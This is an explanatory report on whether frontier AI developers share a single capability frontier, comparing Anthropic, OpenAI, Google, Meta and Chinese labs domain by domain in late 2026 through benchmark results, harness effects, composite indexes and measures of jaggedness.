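# Do AI developers share one frontier? Domain-specific leads and uneven capability profiles

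## What does it mean to say that one AI developer is ahead?

An AI developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models. The best-known ones build general-purpose models, which write text and code, solve mathematical problems, interpret images and operate software. A few companies make the strongest of these: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and others in China some way behind. As of late 2026, different developers lead in different domains. Journalists, investors and governments still often rank the companies on a single scale and say that one leads by some number of points or months. Such a ranking is sound only if the companies come in roughly the same order on every task.

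### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that the developer has adjusted using enormous amounts of example data until the network performs well. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as software engineering, mathematics or cybersecurity. The frontier is the best performance by any AI model at a given date, in one domain or overall, and frontier developers are the companies whose models reach it or come close. There are few frontier developers, partly because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

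Claims about who is ahead mostly rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading the results. In the simplest kind, a model answers a question and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a long task in steps, running commands and editing files. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together.

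The choice of harness can affect a model's score by more than the gap between two rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, reported that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public Python projects, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators therefore have to choose between testing every model in the same plain harness, to learn which model is better, and testing each in the best product available for it, to learn what the developer can deliver. The two methods can produce different winners.

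Chance also affects benchmark scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, the averages ran from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on so short a test. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) shows greater uncertainty. On 17 September 2026, the top entry in Google's benchmark for Android programming, OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra in the Codex harness, solved 28.0% of 30 tasks. Its confidence range ran from 13.3% to 42.0%, so an entry several points lower could easily be just as good.

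A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a widely cited one. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which groups nine evaluations into knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and weights the four categories equally. The index mainly tests English text. The company tests visual reasoning, speech and multilingual performance separately, so a developer that excels in those areas gains little on the index. Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, at 156.3.

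### Why a developer is more than its best public model

All these scores are for models, but the claim that a developer is ahead is about a company. Inferring a company's lead from its models' scores relies on assumptions that are easy to miss.

A developer has several models, and the strongest overall may not be the strongest at a given task. On GDP.xlsx, a test of reasoning over professional spreadsheets that appears in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3% and its Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.1%, but its Fable 5.1, from the line that had topped Artificial Analysis' index in June, scored only 23.1%. Anthropic therefore trailed Google by 8 to 15 points, depending on which of its models is compared.

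Most models also have effort settings, which control how much computation a model uses on intermediate steps before it answers. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% at high effort and 52.9% at extra-high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. More effort does not always help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower at its maximum setting (68.8%) than one step below it (69.2%).

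The size of a lead also depends on whether the comparison includes models that outsiders cannot use. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points but marked it as unavailable. The best available model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 56, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 55. Anthropic therefore led OpenAI by five points in what it had built, but by only one point among the models customers could use. Developers can also deploy a model internally before or without releasing it, and such a model may never appear in a public ranking.

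### Profiles, domain leads and dominance

A capability profile lists a model's or developer's results across domains. For a developer, the natural entry in each domain is the best result from any of its models, so its profile may be better than that of any single model it sells. A domain lead is the margin between the best developer in a domain and the next best. A lead figure is a single number, in points or months, meant to show how far ahead one developer is overall.

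One developer dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. A dominant developer is clearly ahead, but if neither dominates, there may not yet be an answer to which is ahead. Suppose we are comparing two invented developers, Alder and Birch, in a world with only two domains, where a point in one is comparable to a point in the other.

| | Software engineering | Mathematics | Average, equal weights | Average, 40% software and 60% mathematics |
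|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Birch | 65 | 72 | 68.5 | 69.2 |

Alder is better at software and Birch is better at mathematics. With equal weights, Alder is 1.5 points ahead, but if mathematics counts for a little more, Birch is ahead by 1.2. The order flips when software's share of the weight falls below four ninths, or about 44%, even though neither company has changed. Which company is ahead therefore depends on how much mathematics is worth relative to software, and people with different purposes will reasonably weight them differently. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, for example, sets out separate indexes for law, healthcare, finance and other fields, each with its own weights.

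If Birch had scored 58 in mathematics, Alder would dominate, and every weighting that gives both domains some weight would put Alder first. If two developers were evenly matched and each domain were an independent coin toss, one would dominate the other half the time with two domains, but only once in 512 cases with ten. In practice, a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others (statisticians call the shared component a general factor), so dominance is considerably more likely than in the coin-toss case.

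### Jagged against human ability

People in the field call uneven capabilities "jagged", in two senses. The older sense compares AI with humans.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2023 experiment that made the phrase popular. The related phrase "jagged intelligence" is usually credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, 2026). The experiment's 758 subjects, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 and a short course on prompting.

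About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a niche market in 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and received grades from human markers that were 30% to 34% higher. The other 373 had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. Of those without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the course. The wrong answers also did not look wrong, as graders rated the AI-assisted answers more coherent than the unassisted ones.

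The consultants found the two assignments similarly difficult, but GPT-4 could do only one of them. The metaphor describes this unevenness across tasks that a human would consider similar. The researchers had pretested and adjusted the tasks until they fell on opposite sides of the line between what GPT-4 could and could not do. The experiment therefore shows that such a line exists and that skilled people misjudge it, but not how much consulting work lies on either side. "Frontier" here also means the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms, rather than the best performance of any model. And since the experiment used a single model, now long outdated, it has no bearing on how rivals differ.

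Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the metaphor into a measurement. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". Humans are uneven too, and a model with the same pattern of peaks and valleys as people in general would count as smooth. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation:

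z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Clipping extreme z-scores, at 3 for example, keeps one vastly superhuman result from dominating the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across tasks. J is zero for a model that is equally far above humans on every task, or equally far below them.

Their worked example has two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, a z-score of 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against 64.2% for humans, a z-score of −1.02. Together these give a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91, so it is better on both tasks and also smoother. Two tasks are far too few to judge any model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. J also depends on the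 human reference group, and here the mathematics baseline consists of people with expertise while the visual one does not.

The AI Index contains what has become the standard example of uneven AI capabilities. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points. Yet in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three. Because the Olympiad and ClockBench results come from different developers' models, the contrast describes the frontier as a whole and not the uneven abilities of one model.

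### Jagged against rival models

The clock test also shows the other kind of unevenness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read 32.2% of the clocks correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 just 8.9%, both behind GPT-5.4. In the same month, according to Stanford HAI, Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers and the votes produce chess-style ratings. The top four companies were within 22 points of each other, a gap at which voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. Someone who looked only at the Arena would have thought the four companies were nearly equal, with Anthropic slightly ahead, and would have missed the large differences in clock reading.

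A model can be very jagged against humans without being jagged against its rivals, and a line of algebra shows why. Take models A and B and subtract B's z-score from A's in some domain. The human average appears in both and cancels, leaving

(A's score − B's score) / human standard deviation.

Two models can both be excellent at olympiad problems and terrible with clocks. If they are equally good at the first and equally bad at the second, the difference between them is zero in both domains, even though each looks uneven compared with a person. Unevenness against rivals is how much these differences vary across domains. If they don't vary, one model leads by the same margin everywhere, and a single figure fully describes its lead. If the differences change sign, neither model dominates. The two Gemini models above fall between these cases. The newer one dominates, but it leads by 0.30 standard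 deviations in mathematics and 1.49 in visual puzzles, so the size of its lead depends on the domain.

Developers who build models in similar ways should get many of the same strengths and weaknesses. Most frontier models use the same basic network design, the transformer, and learn from data collected across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A common method of further training rewards a model for answers whose correctness can be checked, which suits mathematics and programming far better than tactful conversation. So the plentiful evidence that AI is jagged compared with humans is only weak evidence that developers have different strengths. Morris and colleagues say that models differ in their spikes and deficits, but their calculations cover two models from a single developer. Showing that developers differ requires direct comparisons between rivals'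 models.

### Best at a task, best on average, able to do most

"Who is ahead?" can stand for at least three questions.

A user with a particular task needs to know which model is best at it, but even that depends on what counts as success. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will succeed on all three attempts only 42% of the time, but at least once 98% of the time. One success is enough for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Customer service needs consistent success, so a more reliable model may be the better choice even if its best results are weaker.

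A composite index shows which model is best on average for a particular set of tests and weights. This helps someone who must pick one model for many purposes, but it is a poor guide to how well a model will serve any particular purpose. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its weak spots are difficult to foresee.

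"Who could do most with what they have?" is the question that matters to governments and to anyone worried about power, and benchmarks are least useful for answering it. The answer depends on the models a developer has not released, its computing power to run many copies or let each one work for longer, and its skill in combining models with different strengths. It also depends on how well those strengths fit the job. Suppose Alder's and Birch's scores are success rates, and a project has one software engineering step and two mathematics steps, which are independent and must all succeed. Alder, the leader on equal weights, would complete the project 29% of the time and Birch 34%. But if Alder had enough computing power to make ten attempts for each one of Birch's, and could recognise an attempt that worked, it would be far more likely to finish the project, even though its benchmark scores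 would be unchanged.

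## Which developer leads in which domain in late 2026?

In the second half of November 2026, three overall rankings each had a different developer in first place. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (max) led Artificial Analysis' index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena's public votes with 1,527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the votes by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx, a set of very hard professional tasks, with 19.3% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

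The table below compares developers by domain. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran nine tests for the October version of its index, and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) adds newer results for coding and documents. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives separate versions of Epoch AI's index for math and software engineering. *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* (Vals AI) covers paid work such as finance and software. The rows on cybersecurity and AI research use the first results from *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published on 2 November.

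The evidence is weaker in the image, video and computer-use rows. The image and video rows use public votes from May and June, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and Arena (2026). The computer-use row uses OpenAI's own score, as reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

| Domain | Test and date (2026) | Source | First and second developer | Margin | Strength of the lead |
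|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, same harness | FrontierCode 2.0, 27 October | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic 46%, OpenAI 42% | 4 points | Narrow |
| Software engineering, developers' own products | Coding Agent Index, 18 November | Artificial Analysis | Google 59, Anthropic 58 | 1 point | Tie |
| Web pages and interfaces | Arena votes, 16–22 November | 凤凰网 | Anthropic 1,824, Google 1,769 | 55 points | Clear |
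| Mathematics | ECI for mathematics, autumn | Lee | OpenAI 170 | A record | One index |
| Scientific research tasks | Terminal-Bench-Science, 27 October | Artificial Analysis | OpenAI 63%, Anthropic 59% | 4 points | Narrow |
| Users' own agent tasks | Arena, 16–22 November | 凤凰网 | Anthropic 27.4%, Google 18.3% | 9 points | Clear |
| Mixed professional work | Vals Index, 6 October | Vals AI | Google 68.9%, Anthropic 67.0% | 1.9 points | Narrow |
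| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's launch | EconoTimes | OpenAI 72.6% | No rival compared | OpenAI's own test |
| Reading visual documents | GDP.pdf, October and November | Artificial Analysis | Google 33.4%, Meta 33% | Under 1 point | Tie |
| Image generation | Public votes, June | Artificial Analysis | OpenAI 1,339, HiDream 1,265 | 74 points | Clear, but old |
| Video generation | Public votes, 12 May | Arena | ByteDance 1,457, Alibaba 1,435 | 22 points | Clear, but old |
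| Cybersecurity | GDPx, 2 November | Kan and colleagues | Meta | "Meaningful" | One test |
| AI research | GDPx, 2 November | Kan and colleagues | OpenAI | "Convincing" | One test |

### First overall, but not on most tests

When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of its index on 27 October, five developers each led at least one of its nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total, 58, and led three tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind and led two. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, each led one.

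A day later, Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led four of the nine tests: expert exam questions, scientific research tasks, factual knowledge and one test of automated office processes. Its lead was largest in factual knowledge, where it scored 54 against 48 for Opus 5.5. That test penalises wrong guesses, and Carbon's rate of wrong guesses was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

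Carbon, the best model overall, was well down the list on longer office assignments, one of the most commercially important kinds of work. Its AA-Briefcase rating was 1,609, behind xAI's Grok 4.7 (1,638), Muse Wonder (1,659) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,678), and some 200 points below Sonnet 5.5, which had led the day before with 1,812. A company that wanted reports and presentations would have done better with several models that ranked below Carbon in the index.

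By 18 November Carbon's total was 60 and three newer models had passed it. Fable 5.2 led with 65. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts the newer model at about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61. Fable cost $26.54 per task, compared with $6.44 for Neon.

### Software engineering

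Anthropic has the best claim to lead in software engineering. It ranks first in several comparisons that use quite different methods, though mostly by small margins.

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. A solution counts only if the people who maintain the project would accept it, and one serious defect brings the score to zero. Artificial Analysis ran every task three times in its own harness. Opus 5.5 solved 46%, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and Sonnet 5.5 all solved 42%. The four-point gap is about five tasks, and a different selection of projects could easily erase it. Anthropic also led narrowly in Lee's figures, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version of the ECI and GPT-6 Astra scored 164, although Astra was ahead on the full index by 166 to 164.

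Anthropic's advantage is larger when people judge how a web page looks and behaves. In the Arena's votes for 16 to 22 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 1,824 and its Opus 5.5 scored 1,819, while the best Google and OpenAI models scored 1,769 and 1,766. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5.2's 55-point lead over Google's model means that voters would prefer its page about 58% of the time. The two models' error ranges do not overlap, so the lead is real, but it is modest. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth with 1,751, close behind OpenAI.

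Google has caught up with Anthropic when each model works in its developer's own coding product. On 28 October, Carbon in Google's Antigravity scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, three points behind Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. On 18 November, Google's Neon scored 59 and both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, which is effectively a tie. Scores from the two dates aren't directly comparable. The published scores of Carbon and Opus 5.5 both fell by about four points in between, so Neon's 59 is a better result than Carbon's earlier 59. Neon also cost much less, at $6.86 per task compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

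Two other results complicate Anthropic's claim. Carbon narrowly won the software tasks in GDPx on 2 November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working through a command line. The Kimi result is a success for a Chinese developer, but Kan and colleagues regard the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

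The evidence that OpenAI trails is more consistent than the evidence for any one leader. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell by three points. Artificial Analysis traced Sol's fall to a test of answering questions about code, in which Sol left out key facts more often. Kan and colleagues rank Astra first overall but describe it as bad at software engineering.

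### Mathematics and science

OpenAI leads on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI, so Fable 5.1 scored lower there, though it scored higher in software. Lee's comparison predates Fable 5.2, and a single release can change which developer leads.

Developers are harder to rank by research results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. This old problem asks whether every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together cover each link exactly twice. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

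These achievements matter more than a few points on a benchmark, since nobody could have put the answers in a model's training data. But they do not show which developer is ahead. Every model gets the same questions on a benchmark, while in research each company chooses its own problems, decides how much computing power to use, and has more reason to announce successes than failures. If one company announces two solutions and another announces one, the first may have the better model, or it may have tried fifty problems while the second tried five. A fair comparison would give both companies' models the same unsolved problems and the same amount of computing power. OpenAI has a lead on mathematics benchmarks, but without such a comparison, no developer has a clear lead in mathematical research.

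In the natural sciences, the order has changed with almost every release. One of the two tests Artificial Analysis uses is Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. GPT-6 Astra led it on 27 October by four points, or about three tasks. Carbon was first the next day, and GPT-6.2 Astra was first on 17 November.

CritPt v2 consists of research-level physics questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on 27 October and Opus 5.5 scored 61%, but by 17 November Fable 5.2 led, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. The 11-point gap in October looks large partly because Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Removing easy questions makes it easier to see which model is better, but it also widens the gap between scores. If GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 would both have solved all 30, they would have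 scored 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of about six points.

### Office work and computer use

Google and Anthropic share the lead in office work, depending on the assignment. In October, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase, which tests long assignments and grades them on correctness, quality of analysis and presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Neon raised Google's overall rating to 1,700 in November, still more than 100 points below Sonnet 5.5's rating three weeks earlier. Neon did have the best presentation score of any model, 1,771 against 1,726 for Sonnet 5.5.

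Google narrowly led the Vals Index on 6 October. Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9%, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 67.0%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1%. Google had a larger lead in Vals AI's test of financial analysis, where Argon scored 65.4%. The runner-up, at 61.4%, was also a Google model, so every other developer was at least four points behind.

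Anthropic's lead is clearer on the Arena's agent ranking, which scores models by net improvement. Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, plus or minus three points, followed by Opus 5.5 at 19.1%, Neon at 18.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 13.9%. Most of Anthropic's lead comes from the new Fable 5.2, since Opus 5.5 and Neon are effectively level.

Computer use means operating ordinary software as a person would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the best in the world at this. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Because both models are OpenAI's, these scores are good evidence that OpenAI has improved but no evidence that it leads Anthropic or Google.

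### Visual understanding, images and video

Three developers are nearly tied at reading complicated documents. GDP.pdf, another of Surge AI's tests, asks professional questions about 100 documents with 4,592 pages of text, tables and charts. An answer passes only if it meets all of the experts' criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on 4 September, Muse Wonder Full led with 33% on 27 October, and Neon scored 33.4% on 18 November. With only 100 documents, chance could easily move each score by five points. Neon scored 28.0% at a higher effort setting, a bigger difference than any between the three developers.

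Google also designed a test, run by Artificial Analysis, of office work with complex visual files. Google's newest model, Neon, scored 56%, behind Fable 5.2 at 57%.

In November, OpenAI led in two related areas, interactive 3D scenes and robotics. Human graders rated GPT-6.2 Astra's scenes at 1,318 and Fable 5.2's at 1,271. In an early test of whether language models can understand and plan a robot's actions, Astra scored 79 and Fable scored 75. Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks to the robotics test because models from both companies can do most of the basic ones.

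Image generation has a different set of competitors. In April, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led the Arena by more than 240 points, which Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) describes as the largest gap in that ranking's history. With a lead that size, voters would choose its picture about 80% of the time. The same article attributes the lead to the model planning where objects and words should go before it starts to draw. In June, GPT Image 2 had a smaller lead in Artificial Analysis' own votes. It was 74 points ahead of its closest rival from another developer, China's HiDream, and at that distance it would win about 60% of comparisons.

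More companies have since caught up with the models just below the top. Microsoft took second place on the Arena in August, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). In an autumn version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, the models in eighth to twelfth place came from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google and were within six points of each other. Alibaba's best entry was 14th and ByteDance's was 15th. OpenAI was clearly ahead in the first half of the year, but those votes are too old to establish whether it still leads, or by how much.

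ByteDance and Alibaba were well ahead of every American developer in video generation when the available votes were taken. On 12 May, ByteDance had 1,457 points on the Arena and Alibaba 1,435, followed by Google with 1,372 and OpenAI with 1,368. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from about June, has ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse tied at 1,211, ahead of China's Kling with 1,099 and Google's Veo 3.1 with 1,094. Those scores imply that voters would prefer either of the top two to Google's model about two thirds of the time. General-purpose indexes don't show this lead because they leave out video generation.

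### GDPx and the specialist domains

Few tests compare developers in cybersecurity, AI research or other highly specialised work. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI and chip industries, designed GDPx to do this. Other broad benchmarks choose occupations by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues argue that most early AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models are worth a high price, so a test of the frontier should concentrate on those fields.

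SemiAnalysis made 206 tasks with the help of 14 specialised companies. The tasks cover eleven domains: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (AI research done by AI, whose results can feed into the next generation of models). SemiAnalysis needed the companies' help because only an expert can tell whether a task that models fail is difficult or has unfair instructions.

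At launch the best model, Opus 5.5, scored just 12%. These were the winners by domain on 2 November:

| Developer and model | Domains won |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Quantitative trading, hardware design, chip design |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AI research, materials science |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Biology, software engineering |
| Meta, Muse Wonder Full | Cybersecurity |
| None | Finance, law (almost every model scored zero) |

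Four developers each led at least one domain, so the frontier looks widely divided. But the results for single domains are uncertain because each has few tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly, each domain has about 19, so a model that scores 12% has solved about two, and one more success would add about five points. Carbon's narrow lead in software engineering could depend on a single task, and the much broader evidence from other tests should count for more. Kan and colleagues describe two leads as substantial, OpenAI's in AI research and Meta's in cybersecurity, but both rest on one new benchmark.

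Safety filters on some rivals' models block certain requests, which also helped Meta and Google in cybersecurity and biology. Meta's win in cybersecurity therefore means that Muse Wonder Full was the most useful model for customers who wanted this work done, not that it knows the most about breaking into computers.

Developers' own cybersecurity scores do not show which developer leads. According to Simon Willison, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%, but both comparisons are between its own models. Anthropic also presents its November release as its own most capable public model for cybersecurity engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an independent Cyber Index in September with partners including IBM and NVIDIA. The index covers defence, combining three tests of finding and fixing weaknesses,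 so its leader could differ from the leader on a test of attack.

By 26 November, new models had changed the GDPx ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. Google's Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and its Neon sixth with 10.1%, though Neon had become the best model for biology. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is only about six of the 206 tasks, so it might not hold on a new set. Its lead over Google is much more likely to hold, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly twice as many tasks as either Google model.

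The size of that gap is surprising because Artificial Analysis had Neon only about one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and many users were calling Neon the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues think most of these users don't set problems hard enough to expose the difference and are responding to how pleasant a model is to work with. They find OpenAI's new models very unpleasant. This would explain why OpenAI had no model in the top ten of the Arena's text ranking in the same week that Google held the first three places, but it would not explain Artificial Analysis' result, which does not depend on popularity. More likely, Neon is nearly as good as GPT-6.2 Astra on difficult work and falls behind on the most difficult.

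### How a harness can decide a ranking

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a reported lead can depend on the setup. It consists of 135 abstract, turn-based environments that resemble simple video games, all of which people can solve. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher by using fewer actions.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% in a harness called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it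 from notes.

The choice of harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison credited Astra with an improvement partly due to the software around it. OpenAI had shown in July that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled its score. Tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so Astra is probably far better than Sol, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

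The same problem can reverse a ranking of rival developers. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% when it ran in the Strands harness. Depending on which scores one compares, OpenAI is far ahead, Anthropic is far ahead, or they are level:

| | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness: 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter: 99.9% |
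|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, earlier score: 30.16% | OpenAI ahead by 32.5 points | OpenAI ahead by 69.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5, Strands harness: 99.95% | Anthropic ahead by 37.3 points | Level |

Strands Agents makes the harness and ran this test itself, so its result deserves less confidence than ARC Prize's. The cell comparing the standard harness with the Strands harness is unfair to OpenAI, just as the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% was unfair to Sol. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses. GPT-6 Astra has almost no room left to improve on this test when run in the Provider Adapter.

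## How large are the differences between developers compared with what their models share?

The frontier looks divided in the table of leaders by domain, but much more like a single frontier in large collections of benchmark results, where a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. These impressions can both be right because most of the variation in benchmark scores is between new and old models, or between large and small ones, whereas a comparison of rival developers involves a handful of strong models released within a few months of each other.

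### The case for one frontier

The simplest evidence for a single frontier is that different benchmarks put models in much the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 for reversed orders, through 0 for unrelated orders, to 1 for identical orders. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts models' ranking on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another mathematics benchmark.

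In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found even less separation between kinds of ability. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities, and found that reasoning tests often agreed with each other no more than they agreed with knowledge tests. They also tried to predict which individual questions a model would get right, using either one ability score for two benchmarks together or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved predictions slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks than for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities in these models, separate scores should have helped more with the mixed pair.

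Subjects within a single exam show a similar pattern. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a very hard academic test, and *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) compares 36 models' ability in each subject with their overall ability. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.92 in the subjects with enough questions. This is limited evidence about frontier developers, because the questions distinguish best between middling models and only two or three of the models were in the current frontier's ability range.

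Principal component analysis summarises all such correlations at once. A chart can show each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical one. If good models tend to be good at both, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component runs along the length of the cloud. A model's position on it is a weighted sum of its two scores, using the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. The second component runs across the cloud, at a right angle to the first, and separates models that are relatively stronger in mathematics from those relatively stronger in coding. Twelve benchmarks produce twelve components. If the first accounts for nearly all the variance (a standard measure of spread), one number per model is almost as informative as twelve.

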